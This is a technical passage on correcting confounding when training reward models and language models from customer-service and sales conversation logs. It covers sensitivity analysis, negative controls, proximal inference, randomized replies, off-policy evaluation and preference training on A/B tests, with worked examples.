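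*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) anticipated this problem. Janzing showed that in a certain linear model a penalty can reduce confounding even with unlimited data. He called cross-validation "pointless" for choosing the penalty's size, because the held-out data have the same confounding. He asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions. The model assumes, roughly, that many hidden causes affect the recorded features and the outcome in random, unrelated ways. The confounding then mainly distorts the weights on combinations of features that vary little, and a ridge penalty shrinks those weights most. The shrinkage has to be uneven, because shrinking all weights equally would leave the ranking of headlines unchanged.

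Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out how the best penalty depends on the strength of confounding. With a single feature, let $b$ be its true effect and $c$ the part that confounding adds, so that the log shows $b + c$. Their measure of strength then becomes

$$\zeta = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a phrase raises renewals by 4 points but appears to raise them by 10, then $\zeta = 0.6$, and the best estimate keeps 40% of the apparent effect. A penalty tuned on validation data from the log would keep all of it. When $\zeta$ is 1 or more, no finite penalty is strong enough, and learning from the log does harm. The discount in the earlier example raised retention by 20 points but appeared to lower it by 14, so $\zeta = -34/{-14} \approx 2.4$. A penalty could at best shrink that harmful estimate to zero. When $\zeta$ is negative,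 the log understates the effect, and the best penalty for causal learning is weaker than the best one for prediction.

A strong penalty can also add confounding if the model includes controls. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) calls this "regularization-induced confounding". In the sales example, a reward model with a marker for readiness gave the marker 2.60 points and the annual-plan phrase none. Penalizing both would shrink the marker's credit and shift some of it to the phrase, because ready callers hear the phrase more often. A company should therefore penalize its controls less heavily than the phrases it wants to score.

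The value of 50,000 came from experiments, which a company with only a log doesn't have. A small experiment may be enough. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, use one to decide how much weight to give a large confounded log when estimating which language model users would rate best. The experiment's randomized outcomes make the comparison valid, and the log reduces its random error. None of the six types of estimator they compared was best in every setting. Their proof covers single replies, and they note that its assumptions generally fail in multi-turn conversations, where a user's hidden traits can affect later outputs.

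### Removing a known confounder from the reward

Loghmani's DeconfoundLM corrects the outcome before training. It assumes that the outcome is a sum of two parts and random noise:

$$y_i = g(T_i, F_i) + h(C_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the text, $F_i$ stands for other relevant features, and $C_i$ for recorded confounders. On the rental platform, $g$ is what the title contributes to bookings and $h$ is what the price contributes. If the company can estimate $h$, it can subtract that part:

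$$\tilde y_i = y_i - \hat h(C_i) \approx g(T_i, F_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

It then trains the reward model on $\tilde y_i$ and the language model on the reward model's scores. "Affordable" no longer gets credit for the bookings that low prices bring.

The hard part is estimating $h$. In the simplest case, $h$ is $\alpha p_i$, where $p_i$ is the price. A plain regression of bookings on price would give the wrong $\alpha$ if cheap listings also had better titles. Loghmani therefore used an instrument to get his estimate, $\hat\alpha$, though he doesn't say which one.

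He tested the method on real sports articles with simulated outcomes. The aim was to write cheerful headlines, and a sentiment model gave each headline a score $s$. The outcome was $y = s + 0.1p$ plus noise. The topic's popularity, $p$, was 1 for headlines that named a West Coast team, 2 for Central and 3 for East Coast, plus noise. In a second scenario, which he calls entangled, he also subtracted $10.5s$ from $p$, because sad events may attract more readers.

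After training, each model wrote headlines for 3,000 new articles. The table shows the headlines' average sentiment and how many named an East Coast team. Results for models trained with reinforcement learning are averaged over five runs.

| Training signal | Sentiment, first scenario | East Coast, first scenario | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.476 | 613 | 0.476 | 613 |
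| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Observed outcome | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Observed outcome, popularity in the prompt | 0.802 | 544 | 0.494 | 845 |
| Observed outcome, popularity in the last layer | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |

In the first scenario, the naive model learned to write more cheerfully, but it also named East Coast teams about twice as often as the imitation model. Giving the reward model the topic's popularity as an input removed most of this problem, and DeconfoundLM did slightly better on sentiment.

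In the entangled scenario, naive training hardly improved sentiment at all. Writing $R$ for the points from team names and substituting $p = R - 10.5s$ into the outcome shows why, leaving out the noise:

$$y = s + 0.1\,(R - 10.5\,s) = -0.05\,s + 0.1\,R$$

Cheerful headlines help, but cheerful topics are unpopular, and the two effects almost cancel. As a result, a one-point increase in sentiment appears to lower the outcome by 0.05, while naming an East Coast team appears to raise it by 0.3. The naive model learned these apparent effects. Stronger regularization would not have helped, because shrinking −0.05 can't turn it into the true effect of 1.

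Both models that received popularity as an input still failed to learn the effect of sentiment. On held-out articles, their rewards had correlations of −0.31 and −0.36 with sentiment, compared with 0.80 for DeconfoundLM. Including popularity should in principle be enough, because among equally popular topics each point of sentiment still adds 1 to the outcome. Perhaps the models failed because they needed to learn the two effects together, since sentiment alone predicts almost nothing. Giving a reward model a recorded confounder therefore does not guarantee that the model will use it correctly.

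DeconfoundLM can tolerate some error in $\hat\alpha$. After subtraction, the slope on sentiment is $1 - 10.5\,(0.1 - \hat\alpha)$, so an estimate of 0.05, half the true value, still leaves a slope of 0.475. In a later version of the work, Loghmani reports that DeconfoundLM's objective score is over 16% higher than those of ODIN and other competing methods in the entangled case. ODIN separates known influences such as length from the reward, on the assumption that they have no real effect on quality.

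The test favored DeconfoundLM, however, because the simulated outcomes had exactly the additive form it assumes and the only confounder was recorded. Real effects may not be additive. For example, the word "affordable" might attract guests to a cheap cabin but deter them from a luxury property, in which case $g$ must also depend on the price.

### Confounder or result?

Subtracting popularity is right only if the headline doesn't affect it. In the simulation, Loghmani calculated popularity from the headline's sentiment and the teams it named. Taken literally, his equations mean that a more cheerful headline makes the topic less popular, and the total effect of sentiment on the outcome is then −0.05. Naive training would have been right not to increase sentiment, and DeconfoundLM would have taught the model to write headlines that perform slightly worse.

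Another possible explanation is that a sad event both draws readers and gets a sad headline. Rewriting that headline wouldn't change how many people care about the event, so raising its sentiment by one point would add the full 1. Both explanations predict exactly the same data. To choose between them, a company has to know what affects its measure of popularity. The headline can't affect the number of searches for a team on the day before publication, but it can affect the number of visits to the article.

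The same recorded event can be a confounder for one reply and a result of another. In the earlier complaint example, the threat to leave was a confounder for the discount and a result of the acknowledgment.

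## Testing for hidden confounding without an experiment

A company can adjust the outcome for a confounder only if it has recorded that confounder, and nobody recorded what Tom saw on his screen. Without an experiment, the company can still calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain its results, and look for traces of that influence elsewhere in the log.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

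In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst calculates how strong an unseen confounder would have to be to produce the estimate by itself. In the 1,000 sales calls, for example, callers bought 50% of the time with the useless annual-plan phrase and 20% without it, a risk ratio of 2.5. The company knows the risk ratio but not which callers were ready to buy.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden trait's strength with two ratios. $RR_{TU}$ is how many times more common a level of the trait is in calls with the phrase than in calls without it. $RR_{UY}$ is how many times higher the sale rate is at one level of the trait than at another, among calls that are alike in whether they contain the phrase. Taking the largest value of each, they proved that the trait can inflate the risk ratio by at most

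$$B = \frac{RR_{TU} \times RR_{UY}}{RR_{TU} + RR_{UY} - 1}$$

Ready callers made 80% of the calls with the phrase and 20% of those without it, so $RR_{TU} = 4$. They bought 60% of the time, while doubtful callers bought 10% of the time, so $RR_{UY} = 6$. The limit is $4 \times 6/(4+6-1) = 2.67$. This is more than the apparent effect of 2.5, so readiness is strong enough to account for all of it.

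An analyst who doesn't know the two ratios can set them equal and solve $B = RR$. The solution is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose that all observational studies of causes report, unless they use another sensitivity analysis:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 2.5 + \sqrt{2.5 \times 1.5} \approx 4.44$$

A trait could explain away the result if both of its ratios were 4.44. If one is smaller, the other must be larger. For example, if $RR_{TU} = 4$, $RR_{UY}$ must be at least 5. If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. The discount that seemed to lower retention from 73% to 59% has an E-value of 1.8, so a fairly weak confounder could produce that drop even if the discount does no harm.

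VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. Here the interval is about 2.06 to 3.04, so this E-value is 3.5. More calls would narrow the interval but wouldn't raise the E-value of the estimate. In a log of millions of chats, a phrase with a risk ratio of 1.05 can be highly significant and still have an E-value of only 1.28.

Reward model scores must be converted to risk ratios before they go into the E-value formula. The annual-plan phrase scored $\ln 4$ points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 4. Odds ratios exaggerate risk ratios when the outcome is common, so putting 4 directly into the formula would give a misleadingly reassuring E-value of 7.5. For outcomes that occur in at least 15% of cases, the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the square root of the odds ratio, which here gives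 a risk ratio of 2 and an E-value of 3.4.

Whether 4.44 is a lot depends on how strongly customers' traits predict sales, and some predict them very strongly. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025), a language model rated telecom sales calls from their first minute, and none of the 60% it rated most likely to fail ended in a sale. For a trait that divides customers this sharply, $RR_{UY}$ is practically infinite and $B$ equals $RR_{TU}$. A promising start could then explain away a risk ratio of 2.5 if it occurred in 75% of calls with the phrase and 30% of those without it. The company can adjust for anything promising in the transcript, but the transcript omits the customer's tone of voice, which may be just as informative.

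A low E-value doesn't prove that a phrase is useless. Even a hidden trait as strong as the E-value may not erase the effect, since a rare trait biases the estimate less. The calculation covers only confounding, not missing ratings or faulty outcome labels. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) offers bounds that can be tighter and need one parameter fewer. Still, even a crude bound is better than not mentioning unmeasured confounding. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses 69 comparison papers without E-values, 52 of which didn't mention it.

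### Checks that should find nothing

Another approach is to repeat the analysis with a negative control, for which the true effect must be zero. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative controls and how to use them* that the control must have no causal link to the variable it is tested against and must be subject to the same bias as the relationship under study.

*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a case in which older people vaccinated against flu were less likely to go to the hospital during the flu season. But the association was virtually the same before the season began, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent, so healthier people had probably been more likely to get vaccinated.

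For the sales calls, the company could check an outcome fixed before the phrase was said, such as whether the caller had visited the pricing page the day before. Suppose 70% of ready callers had done so and 20% of doubtful ones. Then 60% of the callers who heard the phrase had visited the page, compared with 30% of the others. The phrase can't have caused a visit the day before, so the check has failed.

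The company could also test a phrase that cannot affect whether a caller buys, such as "good lead" typed in a notes field that callers never see. Suppose agents type it for 80% of ready callers and 20% of doubtful ones, whether or not they say the annual-plan phrase. Among callers who heard that phrase, 57% of those with the note bought, compared with 35% of those without it. This check also fails, provided that no supervisor read the notes and stepped in.

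A failed check proves that something other than a causal effect links the two variables. This may be confounding, but measurement error or missing data can also produce a false association, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls*. A failed check also doesn't prove that the main estimate has the same bias.

Passing the check proves even less. Two biases may have canceled out, or the confounder that matters may not affect the control. If a caller's budget was approved this morning, yesterday's page visits won't reflect it. The confounder may also affect the control too weakly to detect. If only 2% of ready callers and 1% of doubtful ones had visited the page, the rates would be 1.8% with the phrase and 1.2% without it. A sample of 1,000 calls is too small to distinguish that gap from chance, even though the false effect on sales is 30 points.

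Researchers who use negative controls often don't explain why the control should share the bias of the main comparison, which readers need to know to judge the check. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which gave this explanation.

Conversation logs contain many phrases that almost certainly don't affect the outcome, and these can serve as negative controls. Bots and colleagues describe how drug safety researchers estimate the effects of dozens of negative controls and use the spread of those estimates to measure typical bias. Suppose 50 control phrases appear to raise sales by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A phrase that appears to add 6 points is then unremarkable, however small its ordinary p-value. This method works only if agents choose the control phrases for much the same reasons as the phrase under study. Greetings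 that agents type out of habit would make the bias look too small.

### Using two proxies to correct the estimate

The page visits and the private note are both imperfect signs of readiness, so proximal inference can combine them to remove the confounding.

| | Calls | Visited the pricing page | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase and note | 340 | 228 (67%) | 194 (57%) |
| Phrase only | 160 | 72 (45%) | 56 (35%) |
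| Note only | 160 | 72 (45%) | 56 (35%) |
| Neither | 340 | 78 (23%) | 44 (13%) |

In every row, the sale rate is exactly ten percentage points below the rate of page visits. Once the analyst knows what share of callers in a group visited the page, the phrase does not help predict sales. An analyst can find this with two regressions. The first predicts page visits from the phrase and the note. The second predicts sales from the phrase and those predicted visits. The phrase's coefficient in the second regression is its estimated effect on sales, which is zero here. Adjusting for the recorded visits instead of the predicted ones would leave some of the bias.

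Let $U$ be the hidden trait, $W$ the page visit and $Z$ the note. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* gives the conditions, leaving out recorded confounders here, as

$$W \perp Z \mid U, \qquad W \perp T \mid U, \qquad Z \perp Y \mid T, U$$

The visit must be linked to the note and to the phrase only through readiness, and the note must be linked to the sale only through readiness and the phrase. If agents could see page visits on their screens, they might have typed "good lead" or mentioned the annual plan because of them, which would link the visit directly to the note or the phrase. The proxies must also be informative enough. Two yes-or-no proxies can be enough for two kinds of caller, but generally not for three.

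When a company has only text, language models can produce the proxies. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* recommends using a different model for each proxy and applying the models to two separate texts from before the treatment. In a fully simulated test with a true effect of 1.3, applying a model to two separate texts gave an estimate of 1.304. Using the same text for both proxies gave 1.430, because both then shared that text's chance features.

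A more realistic test used hospital notes, with a real diagnosis as the hidden confounder and a simulated treatment and outcome. Two models predicted whether each patient had the diagnosis, each using a different type of note. Pairing echocardiogram notes with nursing notes for heart failure, or with radiology notes for coronary artery disease, gave estimates with little bias. Pairing radiology notes with nursing notes worked less well for coronary artery disease. Some patients had another illness, such as lung cancer, that influenced both types of note, so the diagnosis wasn't the only link between the proxies. Similarly, a customer's chattiness could influence both sales emails and call transcripts.

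Nobody can test the conditions directly without observing the hidden trait. The researchers instead calculate the odds ratio between the two proxies. They stop if it is too close to 1, which suggests that a proxy is uninformative, or too high, which suggests an extra link between them. They set the upper limit at 2 but let the analyst change it. In the sales example, the visit and the note satisfy every condition and have an odds ratio of 3.5, so a limit of 2 would wrongly reject them. The limit has to allow for accurate proxies agreeing often.

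### Script changes, outages and rollouts

Sometimes an event changes what agents say for reasons unrelated to their customers. On March 16, 2018, Southwest Airlines' agents on Twitter began signing their replies with their first names instead of a two-letter code. Gao, Rui and Sun report in *The Value of Humanization in Customer Service* that the share of replies signed with a first name went from 0 to 100% in a day, and that they found no announcement of the change. Customers therefore couldn't time their complaints to get a reply signed with a name.

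Gao and colleagues compared conversations from the month before the change with those from the month after, controlling for trends and the time of day and week. They also compared Southwest with a weighted combination of American, Delta and United chosen to resemble it. With signatures, customers were more likely to write back, and those who wrote back were more likely to reach a resolution. They detected no change in verbal aggression.

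The other airlines help rule out causes that affected the whole industry, such as a storm, but not a change at Southwest alone. If Southwest retrained its agents that week, the effect of the training would be mistaken for an effect of the signature. The result for resolutions has another weakness, since it covers only customers who wrote back, and the signature changed which customers wrote back. Suppose 400 of 1,000 customers write back without a signature, and half of them reach a resolution. A signature brings in 100 more with milder complaints, 80 of whom reach one. The resolution rate rises from 50% to 56% even if the signature made no difference to the original 400.

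A company with several offices can make a similar comparison itself. If the resolution rate rises from 60% to 66% in the office with a new script and from 58% to 61% in another, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both offices would have changed by the same amount without the script. The company can check whether their rates changed by similar amounts in earlier months, though similar past trends don't guarantee similar future ones.

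An outage can serve as an instrument. If the saved-replies menu fails for two hours, agents will use its stock phrases less often, whatever their customers are like. But agents who have to type everything also reply more slowly, and a wider failure may bring in many angry customers. Either could affect the outcome. An outage that removed a single saved reply would be much more useful than one that took down the whole menu.

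In a staggered rollout, each team gets the new script on a different date, as with the support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without the script, as long as managers didn't choose the order based on how they expected teams to develop and the waiting teams didn't pick up the new phrases early from their colleagues.

A common regression for such data gives biased estimates when effects grow over time, because it also uses teams that already have the script as controls. Suppose a script adds 2 points to a team's resolution rate in the first month and 6 in the second. If a second team starts a month after the first, its rate rises by 2 points while the first team's rises by another 4. Subtracting the first team's change from the second's gives −2, so a helpful script appears harmful. Analysts can avoid this by comparing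 each team only with teams that haven't started yet.

### When to quit a sales call

When the decision is whether to end a sales call early, the log contains most of what these methods try to reconstruct. Hanging up after a minute would have produced no sale and taken a minute, and if the call continued, the log records how it ended. Manzoor and colleagues used this to train a model that monitors sales calls and determines when to end them.

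The data came from a European telecom company that was offering its mobile customers a new electricity provider. Over one month, 79 salespeople made 11,627 calls to customers whom the company had assigned to them at random. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and failed calls took up 82% of the time.

The researchers scored a sale as 1 and subtracted for time at the average rate of sales, so 30 more seconds reduced the score by about 0.0085. In hindsight, the best decision was to quit a failed call at the first opportunity and never to quit a successful one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict these decisions from the transcript so far, tuned its thresholds on separate calls, and tested it on 2,438 others. They also tested it, without retraining, on a campaign from six months later.

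The last column below is calculated from their results. It gives the sales per hour that new calls would need to bring in, relative to the average, to make up for the sales lost by quitting.

| Campaign and quitting times | Sales kept | Call time saved | Expected change in sales | Break-even for new calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 60 or 90 seconds | 128 of 132 | 36% | +33% | 9% |
| Original, 30, 60 or 90 seconds | 110 of 132 | 54% | +37% | 31% |
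| Later, 60 or 90 seconds | 328 of 405 | 29% | +10% | 66% |
| Later, 30, 60 or 90 seconds | 275 of 405 | 48% | +16% | 67% |

According to the abstract, the model cut the time spent by 54% while preserving nearly all sales, but the version that achieved this saving lost 22 of 132 sales, or one in six. The more cautious version kept nearly all of them (128 according to the detailed results, 130 according to the introduction). In the later campaign, using the model lost between a fifth and a third of the sales.

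Confounding does much less harm here than to preference labels, because the model isn't used to choose what anyone says. Customers who said "dígame" ("tell me") early on were less likely to buy, and the word can serve as a warning whether or not it affects whether they buy.

The gains in sales are less certain than the time savings, because nobody made the extra calls. Manzoor and colleagues assume that salespeople would spend the saved time on new calls that are as good as the old ones, which they consider reasonable where there are plenty of leads. But the shortest call in the data lasted 60 seconds, and if the company also made shorter calls, an hour of new calls would bring in fewer sales than the calculation assumes. In the original campaign, the cautious version of the calculation has a lot of room for error. In the later one, the gain would disappear if new calls were a third less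 productive than average.

The result of quitting isn't fully known either. The reward doesn't account for customers who might have called back to buy if the salesperson hadn't cut them off, or who might be annoyed enough to cancel their mobile contract.

Some calls also failed because the salesperson gave up. Near the end of a shift, calls were 94 seconds shorter on average, and salespeople shortened the most promising ones the most. The training data label all such failures "quit", so the model may learn to abandon customers who would have bought from a more patient salesperson. It also can't advise a salesperson to stay on a call they are about to end, because the log doesn't contain the rest of that conversation.

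## Randomizing what is said

Customer selection, agent assignment and reverse causation all produce false labels because something that affects the outcome also affects what the agent says. A company can break this link by choosing the words at random. If software decides by coin toss whether a caller hears "You can cancel at any time," doubtful callers still buy less often than ready ones, but they are no more likely to hear the phrase.

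The software has to randomize within a conversation state, after processing the conversation so far. The probabilities can differ between states, provided that they depend only on information the software stores. For example, it might offer a discount to 80% of customers who threaten to leave and to 5% of the others. Among customers with the same probability, who gets the offer depends only on chance, so unconfoundedness and overlap hold by design.

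### What randomization doesn't fix

Random assignment leaves a lot of noise. If one reply resolves 60% of chats and another 62%, a company needs about 9,300 chats with each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a one-point difference, it needs about 37,000. Randomization also doesn't help with missing outcomes, because a phrase can still change who leaves a rating.

The outcome may also be a poor proxy for what the company wants. Suppose a pushy phrase raises sales from 20% to 24% of calls, but 30% of the buyers who heard it cancel within a month, compared with 10% of the others. The company keeps fewer customers with the phrase (16.8% of callers) than without it (18%), but a randomized trial that counts only sales will still show the phrase as better. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that writes news headlines.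 Without a reward for quality, the model's predicted-click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, but its headlines often no longer matched the articles.

Customers can affect one another, too. Suppose a company's engineers can take 60 cases a day, and agents ask a random half of customers, "Shall I get an engineer to look at this now?" Those customers take 45 of the 60 places and the rest take 15. Comparing the two halves suggests that asking gets 30 more cases fixed, but if agents asked everyone, the engineers would still fix only 60. Like most causal methods, the one used by Lin and colleagues relies on the assumption that customers don't affect one another. A company that suspects they do can randomize whole teams or days, so that customers who compete for the same engineers hear the same thing.

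### An AI agent that records its odds

An AI agent can run the lottery itself. At some point in the conversation, it drafts several replies and discards any that are false or unsuitable. The software then draws one of the rest and stores the probability $p_i$ with which it did so. From these records, the company can estimate how well a different policy, or rule for choosing replies, would have done:

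$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i\mid S_i)}{p_i}\,Y_i$$

Here $\pi(A_i\mid S_i)$ is the probability that the new policy would send the same reply $A_i$ in the same state $S_i$. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the company now knows the probabilities instead of having to estimate them.

Suppose an AI agent handles 500 simple faults and 500 complicated ones. It either gives instructions straight away or asks for a screenshot first.

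| | Simple fault | Complicated fault | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave instructions | 320 of 400 resolved (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
| Asked for a screenshot | 90 of 100 resolved (90%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

Instructions look 18 points better in the plain totals, but the agent asked for a screenshot with probability 0.2 when the fault looked simple and 0.8 when it looked complicated. Dividing each count of successes by the probability of the reply gives an estimate of (90/0.2 + 160/0.8)/1,000 = 65% for always asking and (320/0.8 + 20/0.2)/1,000 = 50% for always giving instructions. The analyst needs only the stored probability of each reply and doesn't have to know which faults were simple.

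*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a system that picks artwork and video previews this way. The system logs the exact probability of each choice, and Netflix uses the estimator as its main offline measure for comparing new models with the current one. A company that hasn't stored the probabilities has to reconstruct them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes doing this with models that predicted the coach's choice of tool and style from features of the turn and the user. If such a model leaves out something that influenced the choice, the confounding can return.

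The odds also affect precision. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the new policy would choose evenly among the ten best options. When the data came from a system that tried all options equally, the estimates were often very inaccurate, and many were close to zero or one in small samples. A company should therefore use the replies it might adopt in more of its chats.

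An AI agent that samples its words already randomizes to some extent, but Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, note that this randomness is often local. Ten samples may make the same point in slightly different words, so the log contains few replies that take a different approach. Their method, PolicyLift, sorts replies into a few strategies, chosen to predict the outcome and to occur in many kinds of conversation. It then learns which strategy to use in each context, considering only those that the logged system used there reasonably often.

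PolicyLift produces a reply by drawing from the old system until a draw uses the desired strategy. If the old system uses that strategy a quarter of the time, this takes four draws on average. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that any true gain from choosing better strategies carries over to the replies, because the wording within each strategy stays as it was in the log. A different model that followed the same strategy in its own words might do better or worse. PolicyLift improved on the old system in synthetic and real text-generation tasks, and its developers suggest peer-support replies as one use. It assumes that the recorded context accounts for everything that affects both the choice of reply and the outcome, which stored odds guarantee but an ordinary log doesn't.

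### Why long conversations are harder

If the software randomizes at every turn, each conversation's weight is a product:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(A_{it}\mid S_{it})}{p_{it}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of unweighted conversations that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose a company has logged 100,000 conversations, using a fair coin flip at every turn to choose between a brief and a detailed reply. The table shows how much of the information in these logs remains for judging two new policies.

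| Turns | Always brief | Brief 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 96,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 82,000 |
| 10 | 98 | 68,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 46,000 |

After twenty turns, the log probably contains no conversation in which every reply was brief, so it can't be used to evaluate a policy of always replying briefly. It can still be used to evaluate a small change of policy. A company could therefore improve its agent in small steps and collect new data after each one.

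Another solution is to randomize only one turn in each conversation. The weights then never exceed 2, and the result is an estimate of that reply's effect when the existing agent writes the rest. The health-coaching researchers likewise evaluated each turn separately, and they don't claim that their estimates are unbiased for whole conversations.

### Suggesting phrases to human agents

Human agents won't read out every phrase a computer picks at random, and in many calls they shouldn't. But software can suggest a phrase on their screens in a random half of calls and let them decide whether to say it. Suppose agents say "You can cancel at any time" in 60% of the calls with the suggestion and 20% of those without it. Suppose also that 33% of the calls with the suggestion end in a sale, compared with 31% of the others.

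Agents still choose when to say the phrase, so comparing calls with and without it would bring the confounding back. The company should instead compare all calls with the suggestion to all calls without it, and use the suggestion as an instrument:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{0.33-0.31}{0.60-0.20} = \frac{0.02}{0.40} = 0.05$$

The suggestion changed what agents said in 40% of calls. If the entire two-point difference in sales came from those calls, the phrase must have raised sales in them by five points.

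Besides random assignment, this estimate relies on three assumptions. First, the suggestion must affect sales only through the phrase. If it also reminds agents to ask for the sale, and the reminder alone adds one point, the true effect of the phrase is only 2.5 points. Showing a neutral suggestion in the other half of calls would reduce this risk. Second, no agent avoids the phrase because the software suggested it. Third, a suggestion in one call must not affect sales in another. If agents learn the phrase and start saying it unprompted, the 40-point gap shrinks and the estimate becomes less precise.

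Even with a 40-point gap, the estimate is imprecise. With 10,000 calls in each half, its 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 8.2 points. To match the precision of a trial in which who hears the phrase is entirely random, the company would need about six times as many calls (1/0.4² = 6.25).

The five points apply only to calls in which the agent said the phrase because of the suggestion. In another 40% of calls, agents ignored the suggestion, perhaps because the customer was angry or had already decided. A model that learns to say the phrase in every call will say it to those customers too, and this trial contains no evidence of how they would react.

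Some companies already have most of what they need for this design. For example, if Cresta's prompting software withheld its prompt in randomly chosen calls, the company could separate the effect of an offer from the agents' judgment about when to make it.

### Causal preference optimization

A company can randomize the whole text of an email, headline or other single message and train a model on the results. Lin and colleagues gave an early formal account of this in 2024. Their method, causal preference optimization (CPO), trains a language model $f$ to maximize the inverse-probability estimate of the average rating of its texts, which weights each text $X_i$ by $w_i = P^f(X_i)/P^R(X_i)$. Training therefore makes highly rated texts more likely, and it does not require pairs of texts to compare.

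The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model $\hat g$ that predicts the rating of any text:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big) + \frac1m\sum_j v_j\,\hat g(\tilde X_j)$$

The texts $\tilde X_j$ come from a fixed language model $f_0$, so the researchers can generate as many as they like, and $v_j$ is the ratio $P^f/P^{f_0}$ for $\tilde X_j$. The second sum is the average predicted rating, which is essentially what ordinary training with a reward model maximizes. The first sum corrects the predictions using texts that the experiment assigned at random. Because the experimenter knows $P^R$, the estimate is unbiased even if $\hat g$ comes from a confounded log, and it is more precise if $\hat g$ predicts ratings well.

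Lin and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using two datasets. One contained crowdworkers' judgments of whether comments from Reddit and Gab were hate speech, and the models were trained on it to write less hateful text. The other came from the experiment with passages about the Hong Kong protests. GPT-4 compared the trained models' texts with those of two baselines on 2,000 prompts per dataset.

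| Win rate against | CPO, hate speech | DR-CPO, hate speech | CPO, Hong Kong | DR-CPO, Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the dataset's texts | 51.7% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 47.7% |
| Training on predicted ratings alone | 53.8% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The gains are small, and on the Hong Kong data DR-CPO did significantly worse than plain imitation. Lin and colleagues suspect that the outcome model caused the poor result, since the ratings in that data were hard to predict.

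The test with reversed ratings also supports this suspicion, because DR-CPO's texts got better, winning 54.4% of comparisons with those of the normal version. The researchers don't explain this, but if reversing the outcome model improves the texts, the model probably wasn't contributing much. They also replaced the known $P^R$ with an estimate from a language model because the estimate worked better in practice, although the guarantee of unbiasedness depends on knowing $P^R$.

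They left preference pairs to future work. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) extends double robustness to pairs, where the two components are a model of preferences and an estimate of the reference policy. Its tests used movie reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with annotated or synthetic preferences, and did not include business outcomes.

### Training on A/B tests of messages

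In an A/B test, a company sends different versions of a message to random groups from the same audience. The version with more clicks becomes the preferred response in a preference pair. Because both versions answer the same $x$, training with DPO can't favor one version's wording just because its audience was more likely to click.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, measured how much a model can learn from such tests. They used the Upworthy headlines, which Loghmani had used to compare experimental with observational training. One of their methods models the click rate of headline $j$ in test $i$ as

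$$r_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij})\big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the appeal of the article and $\ell(h_{ij})$ the contribution of the headline. Every test gets its own $\alpha_i$, so a headline earns no credit for a popular story.

Without training, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the better of two headlines 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. It favored headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing reduced clicks. After training on headline tests with the two best methods, it was right 86.5% to 87.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time without this training.

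The test pairs were easier than the choices an editor faces, because Jung and An kept only the most clearly separated pair from each A/B test and left out tests with no significant difference. When choosing among all the headlines in a test, about four on average, the trained model picked the best one 46% to 47% of the time. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* also used the Upworthy data and found that untrained models' predictions of test results are biased as well as noisy. Averaging more predictions wouldn't remove the bias, so it wouldn't replace a test.

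Good labels don't prevent a model from overusing what works. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that after standard fine-tuning on A/B-tested headlines, the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. By the odds formula for preference training, with $\beta = 0.1$, a word needs an advantage of only 0.47 points to produce such a rise, which corresponds to winning 62% of its pairs. "Shocking" may have caused more clicks in the tests, but the tests can't show what happens when it appears in nearly half of a site's headlines.

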